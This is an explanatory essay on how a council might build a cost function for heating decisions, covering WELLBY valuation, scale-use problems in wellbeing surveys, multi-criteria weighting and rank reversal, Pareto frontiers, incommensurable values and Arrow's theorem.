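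Suppose the heating city is in England and can afford to renew the pipes in one of two districts, at the same cost. Each has 2,000 adults. Riverside is poor and has long outages, while Hillside is rich and has shorter ones. Past repairs suggest that life satisfaction would rise by 0.3 points in Riverside and 0.15 in Hillside during the four winter months of each year, for five years. (The district figures are invented.) Four months are a third of a year, so the gains average 0.1 and 0.05 points over each year.

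- Riverside: 2,000 × 0.1 × 5 × £13,000 = £13 million
- Hillside: 2,000 × 0.05 × 5 × £13,000 = £6.5 million

Discounting future years would lower both totals by the same few per cent. The price of a WELLBY affects whether either project is worth its cost, but not which district ranks higher.

To update the price, analysts adjust it for inflation since 2019, then multiply it by the ratio of current to 2019 real output per head, raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 30% and output per head by 2%, the £13,000 would become about £17,300. The 2019 figure remains the official starting point. When a member of parliament asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no update, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Researchers also apply the method to national programmes,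 including an English scheme that offers nature-based activities to people with poor mental health (Dayson, Wilson and Leather, *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, 2026).

The £13,000 is a compromise between two calculations. For the lower figure, HM Treasury started from the value the government already placed on a year in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. It assumed that healthy people have a life satisfaction of 8 and that life at a score of 1 is no better than death. A healthy year is therefore worth 7 WELLBYs, so one WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

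The higher figure comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. If satisfaction rises by β points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, a person with income M would pay M/β per WELLBY for a small improvement. With average earnings of £30,673 and a β of 1.96, that comes to £15,649.

β is a shaky foundation for a price. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, estimate a value of 0.402 from 1.2 million American survey responses, which would put a WELLBY at about £76,000. Their figure describes how satisfaction varies with income across people, so it may be a poor guide to what extra money does for any one of them. Still, the gap is so wide that it would be rash to treat £13,000 as a measurement.

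### The same repairs by willingness to pay

The guidance also has a formula for the yearly income that a person would give up to secure an improvement of Δ points:

willingness to pay = M × (1 − exp(−Δ/β))

For small improvements, this is roughly M × Δ/β, so a person with three times the income will pay three times as much for the same gain. The table applies the formula to both districts, with β = 1.96.

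| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | £15,000 | £45,000 |
| Yearly gain in life satisfaction | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total value in WELLBYs | **£13.0 million** | £6.5 million |
| Willingness to pay, per person and year | £746 | £1,133 |
| Total willingness to pay | £7.5 million | **£11.3 million** |
| Total willingness to pay, with welfare weights | **£18.4 million** | £6.7 million |

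The repairs do twice as much good in Riverside, but Hillside ranks higher on willingness to pay because its residents have more money. WELLBYs avoid this problem because HM Treasury, on grounds of equity, assigns a WELLBY the same monetary value for everyone.

The last row shows another remedy. HM Treasury lets officials multiply each group's gains by a welfare weight. To calculate the weight, they divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. If the national median is £30,000 and the incomes in the table are also medians, Riverside's weight is 2.46 and Hillside's is 0.59. Officials also have to show the unweighted figures, so councillors would see two opposite rankings and have to choose between them.

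The two methods can also disagree for reasons unrelated to income. A study for the British company Anglian Water, which HM Treasury uses as an example, valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property using WELLBYs and £101,500 using surveys of what customers said they would pay. For sewage outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The WELLBY figures come from people whose homes had flooded, while survey respondents valued a reduction in a hypothetical risk. People who have never had sewage in their home may well underestimate how bad it is. But streets that flood may also differ from other streets in ways that the data don't capture, so the WELLBY figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

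### How relabelling a scale can reverse a ranking

WELLBYs treat a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 7 to 8. But respondents' answers alone show only that an 8 is better than a 7, not by how much. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed how much conclusions can depend on the assumption of equal steps.

Suppose ten residents in each of two districts say how happy they are:

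| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 0 | 4 |
| Pretty happy | 10 | 3 |
| Very happy | 0 | 3 |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 1 and 2 | **1.0** | 0.9 |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 1 and 3 | 1.0 | **1.2** |

Both sets of numbers keep the answers in the right order, so the survey gives no reason to prefer either. But East is happier on average under one set and West under the other.

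Some rankings can't flip in this way. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply to Bond and Lang in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, and their later work contains a test for such rankings. The test cuts the scale at every possible point and compares the districts' shares of people above each cut. If the same district leads at every cut, no relabelling of the answers can reverse the ranking. In the example, East leads on the share of people who are at least pretty happy (100% to 60%), but West leads on the share who are very happy (30% to 0%), so the ranking can flip.

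Bond and Lang's result goes further, because two people who both answer "pretty happy" may differ in how happy they are. They conclude that survey data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for ranking groups by average happiness without extra assumptions. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but even then the ranking is secure only if both curves have exactly the same spread. When Bond and Lang checked nine prominent areas of happiness research, the data failed the conditions.

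According to Medical Xpress (2019), they advise giving up on a single score. Lang would rather look at indicators such as suicide, longevity and environmental damage. The council would then have to return to a list of indicators and find weights for them.

### How much do people bend the scale?

*Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) recommends interpreting happiness estimates as medians instead of averages, because stretching the scale can't change which resident is in the middle. This is sound but of limited use to a council. The median resident is pretty happy in both East and West, so the median doesn't show the four unhappy people in West. The council also can't multiply a median by the number of residents to get a total.

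Kaiser and Lepinteur ask how far one has to bend the scale to overturn a result. They measure the bend by how unequal the steps between neighbouring answers are:

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation of the steps

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. Counting the answers as 0, 1 and 3 gives a C of 0.33. But East and West already tie if the answers count as 0, 1 and 2.33, which gives a C of only 0.14.

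In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the UK and the US to find out how unevenly they space the numbers on a life satisfaction scale. After rating their life satisfaction, respondents moved sliders along a line until the gaps between the numbers matched what they had meant. The average C was 0.17 among those who passed the checks for attention and comprehension. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. People may not know how they use a scale, but the survey also included a check that doesn't rely on introspection. Respondents rated their own height from 0 to 10, and comparing the ratings with their actual heights gave a C of 0.14. Judged against these values of C, East's lead over West is fragile.

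Most published results are more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals and searched for the smallest bend in the scale that would reverse each estimate's sign. If any bend is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. With a C between 0.15 and 0.20, the figure is 25%, and it is close to zero for the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the 25% probably overstates the risk, because the search picks the most damaging bend of a given size, while people bend their scales in many different ways.

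The problem extends beyond happiness. In the top five economics journals, 41% of wellbeing estimates can change sign under some relabelling, compared with 58% for trust and 56% for attitudes to risk. A council that distrusts life satisfaction for this reason should be equally wary of survey questions about whether residents feel safe or trust the courts.

A cost function needs the size of an effect as well as its direction, and surveys establish size much less reliably. If the steps on the satisfaction scale are assumed to be equal, Kaiser and Lepinteur's American data imply that a person with an income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. If the scale is bent by a C of up to 0.2, the figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. The council can therefore use surveys to establish with some confidence that outages and high bills both make people less satisfied,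 but surveys are much less reliable for the number it needs, which is how many hours of outage are as bad as a given rise in bills.

### One person's 7 and another person's 7

Like any sum of utilities, a sum of WELLBYs also requires a point on the scale to mean the same for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) test this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for every respondent, so any differences in people's answers must come from how they use the scale.

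Suppose Anna and Ben rate how dark two grey circles are, and most people give the circles a 4 and an 8. Ben does the same, but Anna avoids the ends of the scale and gives them a 5 and a 7. Her ratings fit the rule

Anna's rating = 3 + 0.5 × common rating

If she uses the same rule for her life satisfaction, her 4 is a 2 on the common scale. If better heating raises her answer from 4 to 5, she gains two points on the common scale, but the WELLBY formula would count only one.

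In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found that people differ substantially in how they use scales and that the differences correlate with demographics. This could bias a comparison of districts. If Riverside's residents tend to avoid low numbers, for example, their average will understate their hardship. Kaiser and Lepinteur found hardly any link between demographics and the bend in people's scales, but the two findings are compatible because scales can also differ in step size, as when Anna's steps are all equal but smaller than Ben's.

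Two reviewers each gave the paper a score of 95 in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). The paper is an interim version, and a revision with new survey data is coming. The main risk for a council is that people may use the rating scale differently for their lives than for grey circles. Benjamin and colleagues account for this by separating scale-use habits common to all questions from those specific to one aspect of wellbeing.

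Some respondents use only a few points on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, less strongly, income predict who does this, and that this habit has led researchers to underestimate how much income matters for life satisfaction. In the Treasury's formula, underestimating this effect (β) makes the monetary value of a WELLBY too high.

### Getting used to the cold

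Calibration can't help if hardship has changed what people hope for. Sen's best-known objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction is that people with no prospect of a better life learn to be content with little. A pensioner who has heated only one room for ten years may report a 7, while a lawyer whose radiators failed last night reports a 5. A cost function that directs repairs to the lowest scores would send them to the lawyer.

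WELLBYs avoid part of this problem because they count changes, such as how much the pensioner's satisfaction would rise in a warm flat, even if it is already at 7. But people also get used to improvements. In one of HM Treasury's invented examples, a support programme raises life satisfaction by 0.8 points at first but by only 0.6 after a year. In Riverside, the council assumed the gain would stay the same for five years. If it disappeared after two, the repairs would be worth £5.2 million instead of £13 million.

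People don't adapt to everything. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed people in Germany for many years and reported in 2016 that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. This makes Sen's worry less pressing, at least for affordability, although some people may have resigned themselves to poverty without it showing in the average.

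A steady score doesn't prove that feelings are steady, either. The forum post *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* describes a hypothetical person who discovers that life can be far better than they had thought. They still answer 8, but their scale now in effect goes up to 50. The reverse could happen to the pensioner, whose 10 may have come to mean a life with one warm room. Grey circles wouldn't reveal this, because ten cold winters don't change how dark a circle looks.

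Capability measures do better here if they use facts about people's circumstances. Whether the pensioner can afford to heat the bedroom depends on income, prices and insulation, regardless of what the pensioner has got used to. ICECAP-A is more vulnerable to adaptation because it relies on people's own judgments of their capabilities. The U-index may detect misery that people leave out when they rate their lives overall, but their hour-to-hour feelings can also adapt to the cold.

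### What these measures miss about security and justice

The risk that a network will fail in one winter out of twenty doesn't affect life satisfaction or the U-index before a failure unless residents know about it and worry. HM Treasury warns that small changes in risk, such as a slightly safer road, are unlikely to show up in wellbeing data. Willingness to pay can cover risks in principle, because people buy insurance and smoke alarms, but it gives less weight to the safety of the poor. ICECAP-A measures whether people feel settled and secure, so it can miss dangers they don't know about, such as pipes that are about to burst.

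All four measures also leave out how an outcome came about, so they can't distinguish a family that lost its voucher through a clerical error from one that never qualified. If the council adds up the scores, the total doesn't show how the gains are distributed either. Raising the scores of 1,000 comfortable residents by 0.1 points produces 100 WELLBYs a year, and so does raising the scores of 100 desperate residents by a full point. Capability scores are better suited to setting a minimum that everyone should reach, although the council has to decide where that minimum lies.

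HM Treasury includes justice and security in its definition of social value, and tells officials to consider benefits they can't price alongside those they can. It also suggests calculating how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the repairs in Hillside would also prevent the network from collapsing in a severe winter, and nobody can put a price on that. Riverside is ahead by £6.5 million in WELLBYs, so the council only has to decide whether the protection is worth more than that, which councillors may find easier than saying exactly what it is worth.

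## Combining several interests in one score

No single measure of welfare covers security and justice well, so the council still has several indicators in different units. To combine euros and hours in one score, it has to convert them to a common scale and weight them. The choice of scale and weights can determine which scheme scores best.

### How deleting a bad option changes the winner

A common way to put indicators on one scale is min-max scaling. When lower values are better, the formula is

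scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

so the best option on the list gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Suppose the council gives household cost a weight of 0.55 and outages a weight of 0.45, and the scheme with the lowest total wins (the figures in this and the later heating examples are invented).

| Scheme | Cost in euros | Hours without heat | Scaled cost | Scaled outages | Score |
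|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Q | 120 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | **0.11** |
| R | 200 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

Q wins easily. R costs 80 euros more than Q and leaves households without heat for just as long, so nobody would choose it. But if an official deletes R to tidy up the list, the highest cost drops from 200 euros to 120, and Q's scaled cost rises from 0.2 to 1. Q now scores 0.55 and P still scores 0.45, so P wins.

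The forecasts for P and Q are the same as before, and so are the weights. The deletion changed the trade-off rate, which here is the number of euros the formula will spend to avoid one hour without heat. An extra hour adds (outage weight / outage range) to the score, and an extra euro adds (cost weight / cost range). Dividing one by the other gives

euros per hour = (outage weight / outage range) / (cost weight / cost range)

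With R on the list, the rate is (0.45 / 4) / (0.55 / 100), or about 20 euros per hour. Without R, the cost range shrinks to 20 euros and the rate falls to about 4. Choosing Q over P costs 20 euros and avoids four hours, or 5 euros per hour avoided, so Q scores better than P when R is on the list and worse when it is not.

### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

The Scottish Government's *LHEES* guidance on assessing local heat strategies gives carbon emissions and fuel poverty weights of 0.3 each, and five other criteria, including resilience, 0.08 each. With min-max scaling, the trade-off these weights imply between fuel poverty and resilience depends on how much the options differ on each. Suppose the options ranged from 20% to 21% of households in fuel poverty, and from a network that never fails to one that fails every January. One percentage point of fuel poverty would then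 count as nearly four times as bad as a failure every January.

British officials have instructions to avoid this mistake. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the Green Book, gives the example of choosing a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps buyers choose between them. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much moving from worst to best on each criterion matters to them, and rejects weights based only on the criteria's names.

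Swing weighting would have kept Q ahead of P. After deleting R, the council would have seen that the swing in cost had shrunk from 100 euros to 20, and would have cut the weight on cost to a fifth, from 0.55 to 0.11. Q would then score 0.11 against P's 0.45, the same lead it had at the start.

The weights only work if someone redoes them whenever the list of options changes. The Green Book supplement gives an invented example with four options, each scored on every criterion from 0 for the worst on the list to 100 for the best. With one set of weights, option C beats option A by 83 to 82.5. Both are better than option B on every criterion, so an analyst might drop B. But if the analyst then rescales the remaining scores and keeps the same weights, A beats C by 80.8 to 70.

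A more reliable remedy is to fix the ranges before looking at the options. Suppose the council keeps the original weights and scales cost from 0 to 200 euros and outages from 0 to 20 hours. P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.465, so Q wins. Each score depends only on the scheme's own figures, so Q wins whether or not R is on the list. But the choice of ranges still matters. If the council scaled outages from 0 to 50 hours instead, the trade-off rate would fall from about 8 euros per hour to about 3, and P would win. It seems safest to agree on the rate first and work out the weights from it. With ranges of 200 euros and 20 hours, for example, a rate of 10 euros per hour gives equal weights.

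### Is rank reversal an error?

Specialists call this flip rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who found it in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives scores by comparing two items at a time. They showed that adding an inferior option, or a near copy of an existing one, could change the order of the others. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. This is convincing when the new option gives information about the others, such as a bid from a contractor who can repair pipes at half the expected price. R gives no information about P or Q, so the reply doesn't justify the flip in the heating example.

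*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such irregularities are in 27 combinations of method and data reproduced from the literature. When a losing option was made slightly worse, the winner stayed the same in 96.3% of cases. But 48.1% failed the strictest test, which splits the problem into smaller comparisons and checks whether together they give the original ranking. The winner therefore seems more stable than the rest of the ranking, but a city that schedules repairs in ranked order relies on the whole ranking. The 96.3% may also overstate how stable the winner is, because the test worsens an option only by amounts within its gap to the next one down, which is a milder change than deleting R.

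### Floors and strict priorities

Even when each interest is measured on a sound scale, a weighted sum lets a low enough price make up for any number of cold hours. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same objection to training AI models on a weighted sum of rewards, because enough helpfulness can offset a severe safety breach.

A sum also requires that the trade-off between two interests not depend on a third. Suppose a councillor thinks that avoiding an hour without heat is worth 5 euros if all districts share the outages, but 15 euros if one district suffers most of them. No weighted sum of bills, hours and the district gap can represent that view. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the phrase "it depends" and to try redefining the criteria when they hear it. The council could, for example, replace average hours with hours in the worst-served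 district.

The simplest way to stop unlimited compensation is a floor, a minimum standard that every option must meet, such as the ten-hour limit on outages in any district. Floors are easy to explain, but they exclude options that narrowly miss them, so a scheme with 10.1 hours of outages is rejected even if it costs half as much as one with 9.9. Several floors together can also rule out every option.

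The council could also give one interest strict priority and use the others only to break ties. If security comes first, a scheme with 5.9 hours at 400 euros beats one with 6 hours at 100. Forecasts with decimals hardly ever tie, so cost would almost never matter. Few people who say that security comes first would want this rule once they saw such results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a distinction by James Griffin that suggests a milder rule. One value trumps another if any amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. Griffin's weaker relation, discontinuity, also covers cases in which only a large enough amount of the first value is worth more than any amount of the second. The city could put security first until every district is below ten hours, and then weigh further improvements against cost in the usual way.

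### Sums, products and what lies between them

Other formulas limit compensation more gradually. Let vₖ be a score for interest k from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that higher is now better, and let the weights wₖ add up to 1. The weighted power mean is

V = (Σₖ wₖ · vₖ^γ)^(1/γ)

V is the weighted sum of the scores when γ = 1. As γ approaches 0, V approaches the weighted product, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight. As γ falls further, V approaches the lowest score. The table uses equal weights to compare a lopsided scheme, which scores 0.9 on affordability and 0.1 on security, with a balanced one that scores 0.45 on both.

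| Rule | Lopsided scheme | Balanced scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 1) | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.34 | **0.45** |
| Product (γ = 0) | 0.30 | **0.45** |
| Lowest score only | 0.10 | **0.45** |

If the score is the product of the interests, the trade-off rate between them depends on their current levels. When security is at 0.1 and affordability is at 0.9, a small gain in security raises the score nine times as much as the same gain in affordability. When both are at 0.45, the two gains raise it equally. This fits the common view that people should fix the worst problem first.

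A weakness of multiplying scores is that a single zero makes the total zero. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, scored eight invented suppliers on five criteria with min-max scaling, which gives the worst supplier on each criterion a zero. Five suppliers were each worst on one criterion, so the weighted product gave all five a total of zero. One of them had come second under the weighted sum, and its zero meant only that the other seven did better on the least important criterion. Edalatpanah proposes a new formula in which a zero removes only that criterion's contribution. A council could also keep the product and scale each criterion over a fixed range, with zero reserved for outcomes that nobody should accept.

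### Showing the frontier

Each of these formulas gives one answer. The council could instead ask to see the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if every other option that is better on one interest is worse on another. In the first table, P and Q are on the frontier, and R isn't, because Q is cheaper than R and no worse on the other interests.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, traced a frontier between profit and welfare for policies that select people or items. Each candidate has a predicted profit p and a predicted effect on welfare w, and the policy selects it if

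(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

Raising α from 0 to 1 shifts the policy from maximizing only profit to maximizing only welfare. In an analysis of roughly 40,000 videos that YouTube's algorithm had promoted, the average quality of the videos could rise substantially with almost no loss of user engagement. A single recommended policy would not have shown how little engagement would be lost for that improvement. However, errors in the predictions p and w lead to policies that fall short of the true frontier.

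Changing α traced the whole frontier in that case, but weights don't always reach every option. Suppose the city can choose among three ways of dealing with old pipes:

| Scheme | Cost in euros | Hours without heat |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the leaks | 100 | 20 |
| Reline the pipes | 160 | 12 |
| Replace the pipes | 200 | 4 |

Patching, relining and replacing the pipes are all on the frontier. Relining costs 60 euros more than patching and avoids 8 hours, so a weighted sum ranks it above patching only if an hour is worth more than 7.50 euros. Replacement costs another 40 euros and avoids another 8 hours, so the sum ranks relining above replacement only if an hour is worth less than 5 euros. No rate meets both conditions, so relining never ranks first, whatever the weights.

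On a graph of cost against hours, options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards zero cost and zero hours until it touches only the last option. Relining sits in a dent in the frontier, on the far side from zero of the straight line between patching and replacement, so the sliding line passes it before reaching the last option, whatever the weights. *SURF* (2026) reports a numerical test on two frontiers that are dented along their whole length. Weighted sums with evenly spaced weights found only the two endpoints of each frontier.

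In the same test, the Chebyshev form, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall instead of the total, produced 16 different points. In the example, a scheme's cost shortfall is its distance from the best cost (100 euros) divided by the range of 100 euros, and its outage shortfall is its distance from the best outage figure (4 hours) divided by the range of 16 hours. The largest shortfall is 1 for both patching and replacement and 0.6 for relining, so relining has the best score.

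Setting a limit also works. If the council allows at most 12 hours without heat and otherwise compares only price, the choice is between relining and replacement, and relining is cheaper. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) explains that any option on the frontier is the best choice under some set of limits on the other objectives, but that some limits leave no option at all. The paper reports frontiers with both dents and gaps in the design of load-bearing structures. Dents also seem likely in public works, because a city can't build only part of a geothermal plant.

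Missing an option in a dent doesn't always matter. If the city patches the pipes in half of its districts and replaces them in the other half, the average is 150 euros and 12 hours, which is 10 euros cheaper than relining for the same number of hours. The frontier of Rolf and colleagues has no dents because their policies allow this kind of mixing: they may select a person with some probability between 0 and 1. For heating, however, the mixture leaves half the districts with 20 hours and the other half with 4. Relining gives everyone 12, which a council that cares about justice might think well worth the extra 10 euros.

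With ten interests instead of two, nobody can inspect the whole frontier on a graph. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses a language model to help people explore it. Users say in ordinary words what they want more of, and the model translates this into weights or limits, runs the optimiser and explains the result. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tested it with another language model acting as the user and also applied it to past courier assignments. It found suitable options quickly but less consistently than some established methods. It also sometimes mistranslated a request, so Ceyhan wants users to see the weights or limits and be able to correct them. This seems essential for a council, since a mistranslated request would change the city's trade-off rate without a vote.

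### Eleven people and a campus

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, applied much of this approach to a real planning problem. Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households, needs an energy supply without greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. The researchers interviewed 16 people, including managers, technicians, students and a climate campaigner, and arrived at eleven objectives, such as running costs, exposure to volatile energy prices and the number of lorries that would cross the campus. A computer model then produced 691 possible energy systems, each costing at most 30% more than the cheapest.

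In a second round, eleven stakeholders gave their weights (two people who answered jointly count as one). Most put economic performance first and the quality of campus life last, but the weights on cost, the environment and security of supply varied widely. One person gave the diversity of energy sources a weight of zero because more technologies would need more staff, and another declined to weight the environmental objectives.

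To test the weighted sum, Bergup and colleagues described hypothetical energy systems with different strengths and asked stakeholders whether the systems were equally good overall, as a sum would imply. The stakeholders largely rejected the idea that strength on one objective could fully make up for weakness on another, so the researchers used the power mean with γ = 0.2, which is much closer to a product than to a sum.

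The cheapest system ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder, and no system was in everyone's top 10%. But stakeholders agreed more about the parts. Every system in anyone's top 10% used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity, although the geothermal plant is expensive to build. The university could start with these while stakeholders continue to debate heat pumps and biomass.

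Eleven people on one campus can't show how many citizens would reject a weighted sum, and the model used one rough value of γ for all eleven. It also left out technical reliability, which several stakeholders had called important. But the participants had a practical interest in the result, and they disagreed with the formula that the Government Analysis Function calls standard. A city that uses a weighted sum should at least show residents some of the trade-offs it implies and ask whether they accept them.

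### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers would call the search for a better formula hopeless. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and justice have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this argument to utility functions. A function that gives every outcome a number also ranks every pair of outcomes, so if some pairs have no ranking, the function imposes one.

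The best-known argument that such pairs exist concerns small improvements. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Similarly, a councillor may be unable to say whether a scheme with equal districts is better than one with low bills. If the two were exactly equal, cutting the bills by one more euro would make the second scheme better, but the councillor may well still hesitate. No cost function J can reproduce this hesitation, because if J is the same for both schemes, it must be lower for the second once its bills fall.

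According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reply that one option is better and we just don't know which. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Ruth Chang argues that the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Whether the right weight is unknown, vague or doesn't exist, a council that writes 0.45 suggests a precision nobody has. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that people's choices look the same whether they are indifferent, unsure or facing options that can't be compared, so surveys won't easily show which explanation is correct.

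In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) conclude that no single number can be enough for fairness. They would rather set boundaries, as the law does, and react quickly when something goes wrong. But boundaries usually leave many options, as in Dantzig's example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, and the council still has to pick one.

The usual reply is that every decision implies a trade-off anyway. A council that chooses Q over P spends 20 euros to avoid four hours without heat, so it acts as if an hour were worth at least 5 euros, even if every member refuses to name a price. Leaving the rate unstated can also be wasteful. If the city spends 20 euros to avoid one hour without heat in one street but refuses to spend 4 euros an hour in a similar street, it could have avoided five hours for the same money. This is a strong argument for stating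 the rate, at least where the hours are similar.

A decision doesn't show that a correct rate for trading one interest against another existed beforehand. Kloumann and Tygert note that anything can be described as maximising a function that equals 1 for whatever happens and 0 for everything else, but such a function doesn't help anyone choose. Amartya Sen's account of rational choice doesn't require a complete ranking either, only that people choose an option that isn't worse than any other. Without a complete ranking, though, a council risks drifting. It could move from low bills to slightly less equal districts, and then to slightly higher bills than it started with, and find each step defensible. Broome answers that the council may change its mind, but should then admit that it is rejecting its earlier choice.

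The council may not need an exact rate. If its members agree only that avoiding an hour without heat is worth between 8 and 25 euros, Q is the better scheme, because it scores better than P at any rate above 5 euros. If their range is 3 to 10 euros, the formula doesn't determine which scheme is better, and the members have to debate the choice themselves.

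## Adding up the interests of different people

A council can agree on how many euros avoiding an hour without heat is worth and still disagree about how much each household's hours and euros should count. Each scheme helps some households more than others, so the council must combine many people's claims into one ranking of the schemes, and the obvious way to do that is to vote.

### Arrow's theorem

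Suppose three councillors rank the heating schemes like this:

| | Councillor 1 | Councillor 2 | Councillor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Vouchers | Repairs | Boilers |
| Second | Repairs | Boilers | Vouchers |
| Third | Boilers | Vouchers | Repairs |

Vouchers beat repairs, repairs beat boilers, and boilers beat vouchers, each by two votes to one, so no scheme beats both of the others. If the council votes on two schemes and then puts the winner up against the third, the scheme that enters last always wins, which gives a lot of power to whoever writes the agenda. A cost function can't reproduce these majority preferences, because J would have to be lower for vouchers than for repairs, lower for repairs than for boilers, and lower for boilers than for vouchers.

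The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow asked whether some cleverer procedure could avoid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a procedure for turning people's rankings into a ranking for society might have to meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
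3. If everybody prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.
5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, never produces a cycle but breaks the last condition. Suppose there are four schemes, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. One resident ranks them vouchers, repairs, boilers, insulation, and two others rank them repairs, vouchers, boilers, insulation. Repairs win by 11 points to 10. If the first resident moves repairs to the bottom, repairs drop to 9 points and vouchers win, although everyone still ranks vouchers and repairs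 in the same order relative to each other. This reversal resembles the one caused by deleting a bad scheme, and it gives the first resident a reason to misreport their ranking.

Some methods avoid the impossibility using only rankings or grades. If the council is choosing the size of a voucher, and each resident has a favourite amount and likes others less the further they are from it, majority voting among an odd number of residents never produces a cycle, and the median resident's favourite wins. This guarantee doesn't extend to schemes that differ in bills, outages and fairness, because they don't lie along a single line. Residents could also grade each scheme from "terrible" to "excellent", and the council could compare the median grades. This satisfies versions of all five conditions if residents mean roughly the same thing by grades such as "good", but otherwise the impossibility returns.

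*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the usual interpretation of the theorem, that the will of the people is an illusion, "unnecessary and unnatural" and says it led many economists to treat the study of social welfare as a dead end. This criticism seems right for cost functions, because a planner often knows more about people than how they rank the options.

### What richer information makes possible

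Suppose a policy would transfer money from Peter to Paul, and Peter opposes it while Paul supports it. Most people would approve if Peter were rich and Paul couldn't afford food, but not if Paul were rich and wanted another sports car. Each man ranks the options the same way in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires information beyond their rankings, such as their incomes.

Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by replacing each ranking with a utility function and asking which comparisons between people make sense. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes this as the most promising escape from Arrow's result. But Sen proved that the impossibility remains if the utilities measure how strongly each person feels and can't be compared between people. Suppose repairs raise Anna's utility by 2 and lower Ben's by 5. If their scales have nothing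 in common, we can multiply Anna's by 10 without losing any information, and then she gains 20, which is more than Ben loses.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, set out which rules become available with each kind of comparison, provided that the rule treats everybody alike:

| What one can compare between people | Example | Permitted rules |
|---|---|---|
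| Nothing | "Anna prefers repairs to vouchers" | None (Arrow's theorem) |
| Gains and losses | "Anna gains more than Ben loses" | The sum of utilities |
| Levels | "Anna is worse off than Ben" | The utility of the worst-off or the best-off person |
| Levels and gains | Both of the above | The sum, the worst-off or the best-off |
| Ratios, with a meaningful zero | "Ben is twice as well off as Anna" | Power means |

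The table omits some rules. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that comparable levels also permit a rule based on the second-worst-off person, or on anyone else at a fixed place in the order. Only the rule based on the worst-off person remains if people with lower utility must count for at least as much as people with higher utility. When both levels and gains are comparable, further rules are possible unless one also requires that people who fare equally well under two options do not affect the choice between them.

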